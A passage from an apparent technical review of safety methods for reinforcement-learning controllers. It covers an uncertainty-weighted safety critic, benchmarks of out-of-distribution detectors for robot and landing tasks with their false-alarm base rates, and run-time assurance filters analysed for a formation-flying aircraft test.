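The Uncertain Safety Critic applies more caution to state-action pairs it is more uncertain about. For each pair in a training batch, it estimates this uncertainty by calculating u, a measure of how sensitive the critic's parameters are to that example. The weight on caution is ln(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average. A pair with u = 0.1 and a below-average predicted cost has a weight of about 0.1, while a pair with u = 9 and an above-average predicted cost has a weight of about 4.6.

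A refinement step then moves the most uncertain estimates towards an average of the costs of nearby, less uncertain examples, with closer examples counting more. This assumes that similar actions have similar costs, which can be false near an obstacle. Steering left or right around a pillar may have zero cost, but driving straight ahead, which lies between those two actions, hits the pillar. Bethell and colleagues limit how far each refinement can change the critic, which reduces the damage from a bad average.

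The method's reported reduction in safety violations of about 40 per cent corresponds to CarButton1, a task in which a simulated car must press the correct button without touching hazards or wrong buttons. The table gives average results over five training runs and ten test runs after training.

| CarButton1 | Training reward | Training cost | Test cost | Successful test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
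| No safety mechanism | 6.20 | 9.50 | 71.4 | 9 of 10 |
| Ordinary safety critic | 5.12 | 5.96 | 0 | 5 of 10 |
| Conservative safety critic | 5.48 | 5.57 | 7.9 | 7 of 10 |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 6.38 | 6.02 | 15.9 | 10 of 10 |

The training cost was 37 per cent lower than for an agent with no safety mechanism, but it was slightly higher than with either of the other critics and exceeded the budget of 5.0. The main advantage over those critics was that the car still completed its task. In the harder CarButton2, the ordinary critic again had a test cost of zero, but the car never pressed the correct button. Across the six tasks, the reduction in training cost compared with having no safety mechanism ranged from about 6 to 99 per cent, so 40 per cent is not a reliable forecast for a new task.

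The test costs may use a different scale. Each contact added 0.2 to the cost in training, but in the car tasks every reported average corresponds to a whole-number total over ten test runs, which suggests that the tests counted each contact as 1. On the training scale, the test cost of 15.9 would be about 3.2, which is within the budget. If the scales are the same, the trained policy's cost was three times its budget. Bethell and colleagues do not explain the difference, and a safety case could not use the result until they did.

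As with the delivery vehicle, the average cost can be within the limit even when one run far exceeds it. In the easier task CarGoal1, the Uncertain Safety Critic had an average test cost of 0.7, below the budget of 1.0, with a spread of 2.1. Those figures could come from nine runs with no cost and one with a cost of 7. Even ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69 per cent.

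After training, the critic still checks the policy's actions. If it predicts too high a cost for an action, the system tries random variations on that action and chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost. But the check uses only the cost prediction and does not test whether the current state resembles the training data. If the car met a new kind of hazard and the critic wrongly predicted a low cost, the action would go ahead without an alarm.

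## Experiments on whether detecting unfamiliar states prevents harm

A monitor that recognises unfamiliar states prevents harm only if those states include the dangerous ones, the alarm comes early enough, and the fallback policy works. Early tests of such monitors covered only recognition. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compared how well three uncertainty methods detected changes to the physics of simple simulated tasks or corruption of the images an agent received, and found that ensembles did best. Haider and colleagues (2024) also measured whether the alarms would have come in time to prevent accidents.

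### From a detector to a safety argument

Haider and colleagues propose five steps for developers who want to use a detector. Developers first define the operating envelope, then work out how unknown events could show up in the task. They don't try to list the events, because a listed event is no longer unknown. Next they choose a detector suited to those kinds of event, set its alarm threshold, and choose a fallback policy.

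These choices support different parts of the safety argument. The envelope and the account of possible unknowns show whether the developers understand the setting. How well the detector matches those unknowns determines whether test results are relevant evidence. The threshold and the fallback determine whether detection lowers the failure rate.

The experiments concern environments that change after training. Developers could in principle find gaps in the agent's exploration or learning by returning to the training environment, but they cannot find later changes that way.

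### What counts as unfamiliar

An unknown image can be defined as one whose class is not on the image classifier's list of known classes. A controller has no such list, so Haider and colleagues set out several possible definitions of "unknown". The table applies them to the corridor robot.

| What counts as unfamiliar | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Anything absent from training | Almost every state, since positions and speeds vary continuously | Permits strict guarantees but no generalisation |
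| A state far from all training states | A person closer than any in training | Ignores how states follow one another |
| A sequence far from all training sequences | A jerky journey through ordinary positions | Numerical distance can miss a change of shape |
| Events that a model of the training dynamics predicts badly | The robot rolls too far after braking | Needs an accurate model |
| A changed physical property | A wet floor | The robot may have no sensor for it |
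| A changed meaning | A forklift truck instead of a person | No general way to measure it |
| A different expected reward | A state with a higher chance of collision | The reward is usually unavailable in operation |
| A different task | Throwing boxes instead of carrying them | The states change although the surroundings do not |

A detector can do well by one of these definitions and be useless by another. Suppose the robot is carrying a load heavier than any in training through an empty corridor. Its position and speed are ordinary, so a detector that measures distance from training states raises no alarm. A detector that predicts the robot's motion raises one because the robot brakes differently, even though nobody is at risk. If a person then steps out, the situation becomes dangerous, but the output of both detectors may not change. Only the expected reward distinguishes the harmless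 case from the harmful one, and it is the hardest quantity to measure in operation.

### Five changes to a robot arm's task

The experiments used a simulated arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper, which picks up a box from a table and moves it to a target. The policy receives 25 numbers describing the box, the gripper and the target. After three million training steps, Haider and colleagues froze the policy and ran 100 episodes in the original task and 100 under each of five changes. They counted an episode as harmful if the box fell to the floor, or fell more than 10 centimetres onto the table.

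They also measured how early someone would have had to intervene in each harmful episode. They replayed the episode and stopped the arm one step before the fall, then two steps, and so on until stopping it prevented the harm.

| Change to the task | Episodes that reached the target | Episodes with a harmful fall | Falls that stopping could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0 | |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 |
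| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 | 30 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 |
| Box starts near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 |
| Box moves at 0.25 metres per second | 44 | 68 | 27 |

Success rates don't reliably indicate harm here. With the heavy box, 18 episodes failed but 30 had a harmful fall, so the arm must have dropped the box and still reached the target in at least 12 episodes.

Unfamiliarity is also a poor predictor of harm. Of the 500 episodes with a changed task, 302 had no harmful fall. A detector that flagged all 500 and no episodes of the original task would be perfect by the usual standard, but 60 per cent of its alarms would be for episodes in which no harmful fall was going to happen.

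### Scores for recognition and scores for prevention

The researchers compared three detectors. The nearest-state detector measures how far the current state is from the closest one in its records. The sequence detector predicts the next several states from the preceding ones. The dynamics detector, PEDM, predicts the next state from the current state and action, using an ensemble of networks that each output a probability distribution. Haider and others had introduced PEDM a year earlier.

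Machine-learning researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen step from a changed episode gets a higher anomaly score than one from an unchanged episode. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On average, the nearest-state and dynamics detectors scored 0.90 and the sequence detector 0.89, so all three performed almost equally well by this measure.

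Unlike AUROC, a working monitor requires an alarm threshold. Developers have no data on unknown events, so the team used only unchanged episodes to set each threshold, choosing the score that 99 per cent of steps in those episodes stayed below. An alarm counted as correct only if it came early enough for stopping to prevent the fall. The average notice required ranged from 10 steps for the box near the edge to 20 for the moving box.

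| Change | Timely alarms in harmful episodes (nearest state / sequence / dynamics) | False alarms in harmless episodes (nearest state / sequence / dynamics) |
|---|---|---|
| Large box | 83% / 94% / 98% | 100% / 98% / 98% |
| Heavy box | 10% / 13% / 43% | 40% / 54% / 56% |
| Sphere | 58% / 69% / 81% | 97% / 97% / 98% |
| Box near the edge | 92% / 67% / 75% | 86% / 70% / 52% |
| Moving box | 18% / 32% / 29% | 100% / 100% / 100% |

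Each detector tends to miss hazards that its definition of unfamiliar does not cover. A heavy box looks like any other until the gripper tries to move it, so the nearest-state detector gave a timely alarm in only 3 of 30 harmful episodes. The nearest-state detector did best with a box near the edge, where the position is unusual but the movement is normal. With the sphere, the nearest-state and sequence detectors often raised the alarm only after the fall, although both had AUROC scores of at least 0.97.

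The figures for the moving box are low for a different reason, which is that they seem to include falls that stopping could not prevent. The published percentages fit whole numbers of episodes only if those falls are counted. The dynamics detector's 29 per cent is then 20 of 68 falls, but only 27 of the 68 were preventable, so it caught about three-quarters of the falls it could have helped with. Stopping could not have prevented most of the other falls, so a better detector would not have helped. For the heavy box, stopping would have prevented every fall, but the dynamics detector missed 17 of 30.

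By the same reconstruction, the dynamics detector, the best of the three, gave a timely alarm in about 122 of the 151 preventable cases (81 per cent) and a false alarm in about 227 of the 302 harmless episodes (75 per cent). Once the task had changed, an alarm therefore gave very little information about whether the box would fall. The comparison is slightly biased against the detector, because any alarm in a harmless episode counts as false, while an alarm in a harmful episode must come before a deadline to count as timely. However, operators would experience the alarms in the same way.

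These false alarms all come from changed tasks, but detectors also raise false alarms on unchanged ones. If the errors were independent, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of ordinary steps would raise at least one alarm in about 39 per cent of ordinary 50-step episodes.

### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

About 40 per cent of the changed episodes ended in harm. Dangerous states should be much rarer in service, so a larger share of alarms would be false. Suppose one state in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector flags 95 per cent of dangerous states and 5 per cent of safe ones. Among 100,000 states, it would flag 95 of the 100 dangerous states and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only about 2 per cent of its 5,090 alarms would be correct.

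In general, if p is the share of dangerous states, d the share of them that the detector catches, and f its false alarm rate, the proportion of alarms that are right is

dp / [dp + f(1 − p)]

Catching more dangerous states would hardly help, because the detection rate d is already near its maximum. Raising d to 100 per cent would leave the share of alarms that are correct at about 2 per cent. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent, a fiftieth of its present value.

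A detector like this has some value, because only about one in 19,000 of the states it does not flag is dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 overall. Whether this lower risk justifies 4,995 false alarms depends on what happens after each one.

### What the fallback costs

A corridor robot that makes ten decisions a second with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would get a false alarm every two seconds on average. If it stopped at each alarm, it would be safe only because it barely moved.

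Even far less extreme fallback rates can remove most of the benefit of a learned controller. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a power-grid controller that hands over to a conventional optimisation program when its epistemic uncertainty is high. With a cautious threshold, the fallback ran in 75.8 per cent of test episodes and removed 94.0 per cent of the extra constraint cost in critical states. A more permissive threshold reduced fallback to 61.5 per cent of episodes and still removed 88.0 per cent of that cost. But if the conventional program has to run in most episodes, the developers have to explain what the learned controller adds.

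Stopping can also cause accidents. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and a vehicle that brakes without warning may be hit from behind. Stopping is usually harmless for a robot arm above a table, though it did not help when a box was already moving. In the base-rate example, if each of the 95 correct alarms prevents one accident, the monitor does more harm than good when more than about 1.9 per cent of the 4,995 needless stops cause an equally serious accident.

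Some designers therefore choose the fallback to fit the situation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes FORTRESS, which uses large pretrained models to help plan a fallback for a mobile robot while it is running. FORTRESS accepts a plan as safe if it does not come close to a known failure state. This check is weak in unfamiliar situations, where the relevant failure may not be known. Another design in the same review uses forward reachability to check for unsafe states a short time ahead, and hands control to a safety controller if it finds one. This trigger responds to predicted danger whether or not the situation is new, but it needs a reliable model of the system's motion.

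### Faults that last

The arm's changes were constant throughout an episode, and many other tests had used random noise that was independent from one step to the next. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, objected that real faults often persist, like dust on a camera lens. They generated correlated errors Y with the rule

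Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where ε is fresh random noise and φ controls how much of the last error remains. They also used a version in which each error depends on the one two steps earlier.

A detector that checks one step at a time can miss slowly changing errors. With φ = 0.95, the typical jump between successive errors is about 4.5 times smaller than it would be for independent errors of the same overall size. If a rangefinder reads half a metre too far at one moment and 0.48 metres too far at the next, the robot seems to be moving almost exactly as predicted, even though its measured distance from a person is badly wrong.

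Nasvytis and colleagues applied the noise either to the agent's observations or to the state itself before each transition. They call the first a sensory anomaly and the second, which changes the dynamics, a semantic anomaly. Existing detectors failed on these tests. The team's detector, DEXTER, computes hundreds of statistics for each sensor over a short time window. It then uses isolation forests, which split the data at random and treat a point as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. Another version adds up the evidence over many steps, so a series of slightly odd readings can trigger an alarm even if no single reading would.

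Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) found in *DEEDEE* that two statistics were often enough to detect unfamiliar states. DEEDEE records the average of each sensor's last ten readings, which reveals a lasting shift, and the similarity of the newest reading to the others, which reveals a change in short-term behaviour. It trained in about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. In the pole-balancing task CartPole, with correlated noise in the observations, PEDM scored an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.62, barely better than guessing. DEXTER scored between 0.81 and 0.93, and DEEDEE between 0.84 and 0.96.

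DEEDEE is not a general replacement for PEDM, however. Aljaafari and colleagues state that it beat PEDM in all 12 tests with noisy observations, but their table shows PEDM ahead in one, by 0.87 to 0.82. PEDM's lead was much larger when they severely changed the dynamics of a simulated reaching arm. In four of those five tests, PEDM scored at least 0.95 and DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72.

The researchers defined the noise levels in these tests by their effect on reward, so the levels also give a rough indication of harm. Light noise reduced the CartPole agent's reward by 1 per cent, and strong noise reduced it by 50 per cent. When the noise was correlated from each step to the next, DEEDEE scored 0.90 for light noise and 0.93 for strong noise, which means it detected a trivial disturbance almost as well as one that halved the agent's reward.

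### What a statistical guarantee covers

In *Guaranteeing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025), Mohit Prashant, Arvind Easwaran and colleagues offered a guarantee for detecting unfamiliar events, which they define as transitions that would have been improbable in training. Neural networks learn which next states normally follow each state and action. Conformal prediction, a method for setting thresholds with known error rates, then determines how large the networks' errors must be to trigger an alarm.

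Conformal prediction usually works by ranking scores. Suppose developers score 999 ordinary transitions and set the threshold at the 950th lowest score. If a new ordinary transition is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, however the scores are distributed and however poor the networks are. But this limits only false alarms, and only while new transitions come from the same source as the calibration data. Poor networks could keep the false alarm rate at 5 per cent and still miss most unfamiliar transitions. The ranking also does not show which unfamiliar transitions lead to harm.

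### Comparing detectors on equal terms

Anomaly scores often rise during an ordinary episode, for instance because motion near a landing is harder to predict. This rise can look like detection when a test compares the steps after a fault with earlier steps of the same run. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) corrected for this by comparing each disturbed step with the same step of an undisturbed run. One detector's average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539, so most of its apparent accuracy had come from distinguishing late steps from early ones.

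The experiments tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault, using a single policy for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Each fault began at step 166 of 500, leaving 334 steps to detect it. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each of six faults.

| Fault | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of disturbed steps | Average delay before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
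| Random sensor noise | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 steps |
| Stuck actuator | 0.919 | 51% | 45 steps |
| Sudden change in dynamics | 0.927 | 17% | 297 steps |
| Gradual change in dynamics | 0.869 | 49% | 326 steps |
| Delayed observations | 0.697 | 85% | 323 steps |
| Changed dynamics for one action only | 0.636 | 88% | 334 steps (no alarm) |

PEDM had the highest AUROC for the last four faults, but its alarm usually came near the end of the episode, if at all, because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in any ordinary validation data. This threshold prevents nearly all false alarms but makes a timely warning unlikely. A detector based on simple statistics over a moving window had a slightly lower AUROC for the sudden change (0.899) but raised its alarm after 27 steps.

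A follow-up, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), tested a new signal based on ideas from the physics of irreversible processes. One network predicts the next state from the present state and action, and another works backwards from the next state to the present one. Some ordinary transitions are hard to predict in either direction. The researchers hoped that comparing the two networks would cancel out this shared difficulty and leave only what was abnormal about a transition.

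The experiment compared fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. The new detector had the highest AUROC, 0.958 compared with 0.917 for PEDM. When catching 95 per cent of disturbed steps, it had a false alarm rate of 12.8 per cent, compared with 22.0 per cent for PEDM. It raised its alarm after an average of 11.1 steps.

The backward network did not measurably improve the detector. In a comparison planned in advance, Mittag and colleagues found no significant difference in AUROC between the full detector and a version that used only the forward network. The forward-only version gave its alarm about two steps sooner, and they recommend using it. The gains came from averaging the score over 20 steps, which added 0.040 to AUROC, taking account of the action, which added 0.010, and correcting for the normal score at each point in an episode, which added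 0.009.

Even with this detector, fewer than 1 per cent of alarms would be correct if one step in 1,000 were dangerous and the reported error rates carried over to dangerous steps. Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms can cause needless shutdowns or lead operators to ignore alerts.

The main comparison also covers only four kinds of fault, because the researchers could not adjust the others reliably in every environment. This excluded delayed observations, one of the hardest cases in LunarLander. For three of the four faults, the researchers altered the recorded observations after the episode was over, so the policy never acted on the altered readings and they could not have led to harm. These tests measure how quickly a detector flags a fault, but do not show whether it would do so before an accident.

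### Predicting violations instead of novelty

A monitor can also be trained to predict harm directly, without checking whether a state is unfamiliar. SMARLA, which Amirhossein Zolfagharian and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups states to which the agent assigns similar action values and learns from past episodes which groups tend to precede a safety violation. At each step, it estimates the probability that the episode will end in a violation. In tests on standard simulated control tasks, it could predict violations about halfway through an episode.

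This is close to defining the unknown by expected reward, but it uses the agent's own estimate because the actual reward is unavailable in operation. An alarm could therefore go off at a familiar junction where the policy often turns too late, but need not go off for a heavy load in an empty corridor. Because the estimate comes from training, it can be wrong in new situations. An agent that has only gripped boxes may assign a high value to lifting a sphere until the sphere slips. SMARLA also needs examples of violations to learn from, and the robot arm's 100 unchanged episodes contained none.

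SMARLA can also produce many false alarms when failures are rare, but how much this matters depends on how much of the robot's operation each alarm covers. If 5 per cent of safe missions produced a false alarm, a robot on 100 missions a day would stop needlessly about five times a day. That would be a nuisance, but far more manageable than a false alarm every two seconds.

Developers can look for the missing violations before deployment. STARLA, a testing method from Zolfagharian's group, uses a genetic algorithm to alter and recombine recorded episodes, guided by a model that predicts which episodes will fail. On two standard tasks, it found more failures than random testing with the same budget. Developers could use these failures to train a monitor like SMARLA, but the failures would come from their existing simulator, so they would include a heavy box only if somebody had added one to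 it.

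## A formation-flying aircraft with a safety filter

An alarm for unfamiliar states can go off when nothing is wrong and miss a dangerous state that looks ordinary. A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes, whether or not the state is familiar, and changes or replaces the action if it could lead to a hazard. Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. Reinforcement learning researchers often use the term "shield" for a filter that works during training.

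*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analysed the hazards of a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, with a safety filter, flies one aircraft into formation with another. The analysis used STPA and kept its control structure, which RL-STPA replaces with mission phases. It produced a list of requirements, but there were no flight data to show whether meeting them would be enough.

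### The aircraft and the people

A human pilot flies the lead aircraft through planned manoeuvres. The second aircraft, the wingman, starts some distance away and has to reach a moving point near the lead, then stay close to that point for a set time. The wingman would be either an X-62 VISTA (a modified F-16) or a Learjet, both equipped for testing experimental flight controls. The wingman stands in for an uncrewed aircraft but carries a safety pilot, who can take over at any moment, and a test engineer, who turns the network on and off. A test conductor on the ground watches the data and can stop the test.

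The network outputs pitch, roll, yaw and speed commands, which go first to the filter. The filter enforces a minimum distance from the lead and a geofence, the boundary of the permitted airspace. A separate envelope monitor checks quantities such as speed, angle of attack and the load on the airframe. If one of them passes its limit, or if the safety pilot asks for control, the monitor signals the control selector, which switches from the filter's commands to the pilot's.

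The agents that flew the uncrewed XQ-58A in 2023 had simpler protection. Limiters clipped their commands to fixed ranges, and an envelope trip disabled an agent that exceeded a speed or altitude limit. Fixed limits can stop an aircraft from flying too fast, but they don't account for other aircraft's positions.

### Which hazards the filter covers

Hobbs and colleagues list six hazards. The table gives their design's main protection against each hazard and an example of how the hazard could still occur.

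| Hazard | Main protection | How it could still occur |
|---|---|---|
| Too close to another aircraft or terrain | Filter for the lead, altitude limits for terrain, safety pilot for other traffic | The lead reports a wrong position |
| Loss of control | Envelope monitor and safety pilot | The filter steers into the lead's jet wash |
| Leaving the permitted airspace | Filter | Someone enters the wrong boundary |
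| Excessively aggressive manoeuvre | Envelope monitor and safety pilot | The filter's own avoiding turn is too hard |
| Loss of test data | Checks on the recording software | The software runs out of time to send the data |
| Planned test not carried out | Limits on unnecessary interventions | The filter or monitor steps in when it need not |

The filter addresses the network's part in the first and third hazards by correcting any command to turn towards the lead, whatever the reason for the command. But the unsafe control actions show how the filter can fail to prevent these two hazards, and how it can cause four of the hazards itself.

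| Component | Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Commands a manoeuvre that would bring the aircraft too close | Training ignored safety constraints | Train with penalties for unsafe behaviour, with the filter running, or both |
| Filter | Sends an unsafe command | Wrong position data | Check inputs against recent values and the aircraft's limits, and alert the pilot if they are implausible |
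| Filter | Sends the right command too late | The calculation overruns its time slot | Finish within part of the slot |
| Filter | Sends a command that the selector misreads | One uses feet per second and the other knots | Use the units and format that the selector expects |
| Envelope monitor | Does not switch to the pilot when a limit is passed | A fault in the monitor | Switch to the pilot by default after a fault |
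| Safety pilot | Takes over too late | Distraction, or losing sight of the lead | End the test if either lasts too long |

The units error shows why a correct filter algorithm is not enough. A speed command of 500 feet per second is about 296 knots. If the selector treats the number as knots, the aircraft tries to fly at 500 knots, even though the network and the filter both calculated correctly.

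Handing control to the pilot also creates hazards. If the envelope monitor wrongly indicates that the computer is still flying, the pilot may not realise that nobody is in control. Hobbs and colleagues also note that the network could stay within every limit and still put the pilot under physical stress, for instance through repeated hard turns. The pilot would then be less able to take over and rescue the aircraft.

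The network, the filter and the envelope monitor all receive their position data from the same source, so a single error there can affect all three. The pilot's view of the lead is the only independent check, but the filter does nothing to preserve it. Keeping the lead in view is one of four "soft" constraints, which training encourages and the safety pilot watches, but which no component enforces. Another is that the wingman should close at less than 10 feet per second when it is between 100 and 300 feet from the lead. From 100 feet away, the aircraft would meet in ten seconds at that speed, but in one second if the network violated the constraint and closed at 100 feet per second.

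Seven of the 16 requirements for the filter's output rely at least partly on alerting the pilot or test engineer, or on the pilot watching or taking over. This may be reasonable for a test flight with two people on board. A safety case for an uncrewed aircraft could reuse those requirements only if something else did the pilot's job.

### Switching to a backup controller

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes two main filter designs. Both depend on a safe set, which contains a state only if some available sequence of actions keeps the system within its limits from then on. A robot moving too fast to stop before it reaches a wall is therefore already outside the safe set, even though it hasn't hit the wall yet.

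The simpler design, known as the Simplex architecture, has a backup controller and a switch. At each step, the filter uses a model of the aircraft to predict the state that the policy's action would produce. If that state is in the safe set, the filter allows the action. If not, the backup controller takes over. The backup can keep the system in the safe set from any state inside it. Since the filter only allows actions that end inside the set, the backup can still take over safely at the next step, however the policy chose its action.

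Fighter aircraft already use such a system to protect human pilots. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicted an impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

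### Making the smallest change

A switch can be abrupt, and near the edge of the safe set it may flip rapidly between the policy and the backup. Have Leash would use the other main design, which changes the policy's action only as much as necessary. Like a barrier certificate, it uses a function h(x) of the state x that is zero or above inside the safe set and negative outside it. At each moment, the filter chooses the action u that

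minimises ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

The first part keeps u as close as possible to the policy's action. The second is the barrier condition. The filter enforces this condition by changing the policy's actions, whereas a certificate proves something about a finished policy. The rate of change dh/dt depends on the state and on u, and α is a positive constant. The general version replaces αh with any increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero. If α is 0.5 per second and h is 10, h may fall by at most 5 per second. When h is 1, the limit is 0.5 per second, and when h is zero, it may not fall at all. The state can therefore approach the edge of the safe set but not cross it.

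Consider a vehicle that approaches a wall at speed v and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Its braking distance is v²/10, so a suitable h is the distance to the wall minus v²/10. If the vehicle brakes at b m/s², then dh/dt = −v + vb/5. At 10 m/s and 20 metres from the wall, h is 10, and with α = 0.5 the barrier condition becomes

−10 + 2b + 5 ≥ 0

The vehicle must therefore brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. At 30 metres the filter requires no braking, and at 10 metres it requires the full 5 m/s². If the policy is already braking hard enough, the filter does not change its action. A switch would let the policy continue at 10 m/s until about 10 metres from the wall and then brake as hard as possible.

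The barrier condition protects the vehicle only if every state in the safe set has an available action that satisfies it. If h were only the distance to the wall, a fast vehicle close to the wall would have a positive h but could not stop in time. The equation would also fail because braking changes the distance only by first changing the speed, so b would not appear in dh/dt.

Hobbs and colleagues compared the designs by simulating nearly the same problem with a main controller that always commanded full acceleration towards the obstacle. The switching and smallest-change filters kept the system within similar regions, but the smallest-change filters intervened more gradually and were slightly more cautious.

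### State error in the filter

The filter needs the correct state to check whether an action is safe. If its sensor readings are wrong, it can approve a dangerous action and still satisfy every equation above.

Suppose the vehicle's brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond. At 10 m/s, it travels 1 metre before braking starts and 10 metres while braking, so it needs 11 metres to stop. A filter that reads a distance of 12 metres to the wall and a speed of 10 m/s would let it continue for the moment. But if the distance reading can be 1 metre too long and the speed reading 0.5 m/s too low, the wall may be 11 metres away and the speed 10.5 m/s. Stopping then takes about 12.1 metres, so even if the vehicle brakes at once, it hits the wall at about 3.3 m/s.

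To rule this out, the filter must assume the worst combination of errors. If the readings are d and v, the errors are at most e_d and e_v, the delay is t and the braking is b, it must start braking while

d ≥ (v + e_v)t + (v + e_v)²/(2b) + e_d

The required distance reading for this vehicle is about 13.1 metres, 2.1 metres more than with perfect sensors. This margin has to grow with speed because a 0.5 m/s error matters more at higher speeds. At 30 m/s, the margin for the same sensor errors is about 4.1 metres.

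The filter also needs a believable upper limit on the errors. If distance errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, about 2.3 per cent of readings are more than 1 metre too long. One such reading among accurate ones may delay braking by a single control step, in which the vehicle travels about a metre if the filter checks ten times a second. A lasting fault, such as a dirty sensor, can delay braking until the vehicle hits the wall.

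Formation flight adds another source of state error, because the wingman depends on position reports from the lead. Suppose both aircraft fly in the same direction at 150 metres per second, with the wingman 40 metres behind. If the lead's report is half a second old, it places the lead 75 metres behind its true position, and so 35 metres behind the wingman. A filter that treated the report as current could speed up to increase the separation, and so fly towards the real aircraft. This is why Hobbs and colleagues treat a missing or incorrect timestamp as an unsafe control action. They require synchronised clocks and a report whose parts all come from the same moment. With a correct timestamp and velocity, the wingman can estimate how far the lead has moved since it sent the report.

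A larger margin protects against bigger errors but can keep the aircraft from flying in formation. If the aircraft must stay 30 metres apart and each measured position may be wrong by 5 metres, the measured separation has to be at least 40 metres, so the filter would keep the wingman out of a formation position 35 metres from the lead. Unnecessary interventions can also lead people to disable the protection. One pilot told researchers studying the F-16 system that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. The system's designers considered an intervention acceptable only if less than 1.5 seconds remained before the last possible moment to avoid the ground.

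### Whether only the filter needs full verification

The main argument for filters is that they reduce the work needed to show that a system is safe. Hobbs and colleagues claim that verifying safety gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change that controller. If so, a team could retrain a policy without losing its safety evidence, which the developers of the forest drone and the delivery vehicle could not do.

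The potential saving in testing is large. In commercial aviation, the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure is one per billion flight hours. Showing by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below this threshold would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight.

The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that runs control programs from outside users, relies on this argument to protect real robots. Its staff cannot check every program in advance, so a smallest-change filter prevents collisions whatever the program commands. The filter's task is easier there than in formation flight, because motion-capture cameras track the robots in a 12-by-14-foot arena and a simple model describes how they move. The wingman relies on radio reports from another aircraft, and neither aircraft can stop.

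A proof about the filter can show that the wingman keeps its distance and stays inside the geofence, provided the model and the state data are good enough, but it does not show that the network will avoid jet wash, keep the lead in view or ever reach its formation position. Hobbs and colleagues say that a filter should add to confidence in the main controller rather than replace it.

The filter also needs careful checking. One formula in the 2021 paper says to switch to the backup controller when h(x) ≥ ε, where ε is a small positive number. Since h is largest deep inside the safe set, a filter built from this formula would use the backup where the system was safest and return control to the policy near the edge. The surrounding text and the paper's algorithm state the correct rule. The error shows that even a simple filter can be wrong, but a reviewer can find a reversed inequality in a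 short program far more easily than a dangerous tendency in a large network, which supports the case for filters.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) apply this reasoning to certification. They think a neural-network controller is difficult or impossible to certify under the US military's airworthiness criteria, and they develop an assurance argument for such a controller with a smallest-change filter.

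### Hazards outside the filter's rules

A filter can enforce only the rules its designers gave it. The Have Leash filter has no model of jet wash, so it could avoid a collision by sending the wingman into the turbulent air behind the lead. Defenders of filters can reply that a hazard analysis finds such gaps before flight and other safeguards cover them. In this case, the safety pilot watches for jet wash.

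The test plan also minimises unforeseen conditions by allowing only two aircraft in formation, in daylight and clear weather. The human pilots take over and end the flight if anything falls outside the plan. But Hobbs and colleagues assume that the pilots or ground crew will notice. That is plausible for a storm cloud or a stray aircraft, but less so for a position report whose error slowly grows to 20 metres. Without people on board, the aircraft would again need a detector for unfamiliar states, and such detectors miss some of these states and raise false alarms.

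Even rules that the designers foresaw can conflict. If the only way to avoid the lead aircraft is to cross the geofence, separate filters may deal with the more urgent danger first and break the other rule. A single filter that handles both rules can search for a manoeuvre that satisfies both, but it costs more to develop.

### When the model is wrong

The filter bases every prediction on a model of the system's motion. If the vehicle's brakes can slow it by only 4 m/s² on a wet road, the safe reading at 10 m/s rises from 13.1 to about 15.8 metres. A filter that still assumes 5 m/s² will start braking too late, even with the full margin for sensor error. Hobbs and colleagues accept that a guarantee no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from its model.

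One remedy is to require the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within a stated range, such as every gust up to a given strength. The same worst-case approach can cover weak brakes. The model no longer has to be exact, but the limit on its error has to be correct, and a wider limit restricts the policy more.

Some disturbances have no natural upper limit. Esmaeili, Niknejad and Modares (2025), in *Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems*, criticise barrier filters for depending heavily on precise models and for correcting actions without looking ahead. They learn a safe controller directly from recorded data and combine it with the reinforcement learning controller. At each step, one number sets how much each contributes to the final action. They aim to keep the system within its limits with at least a chosen probability at each moment.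 This is a Level II claim, so the risk can still add up over a long mission.

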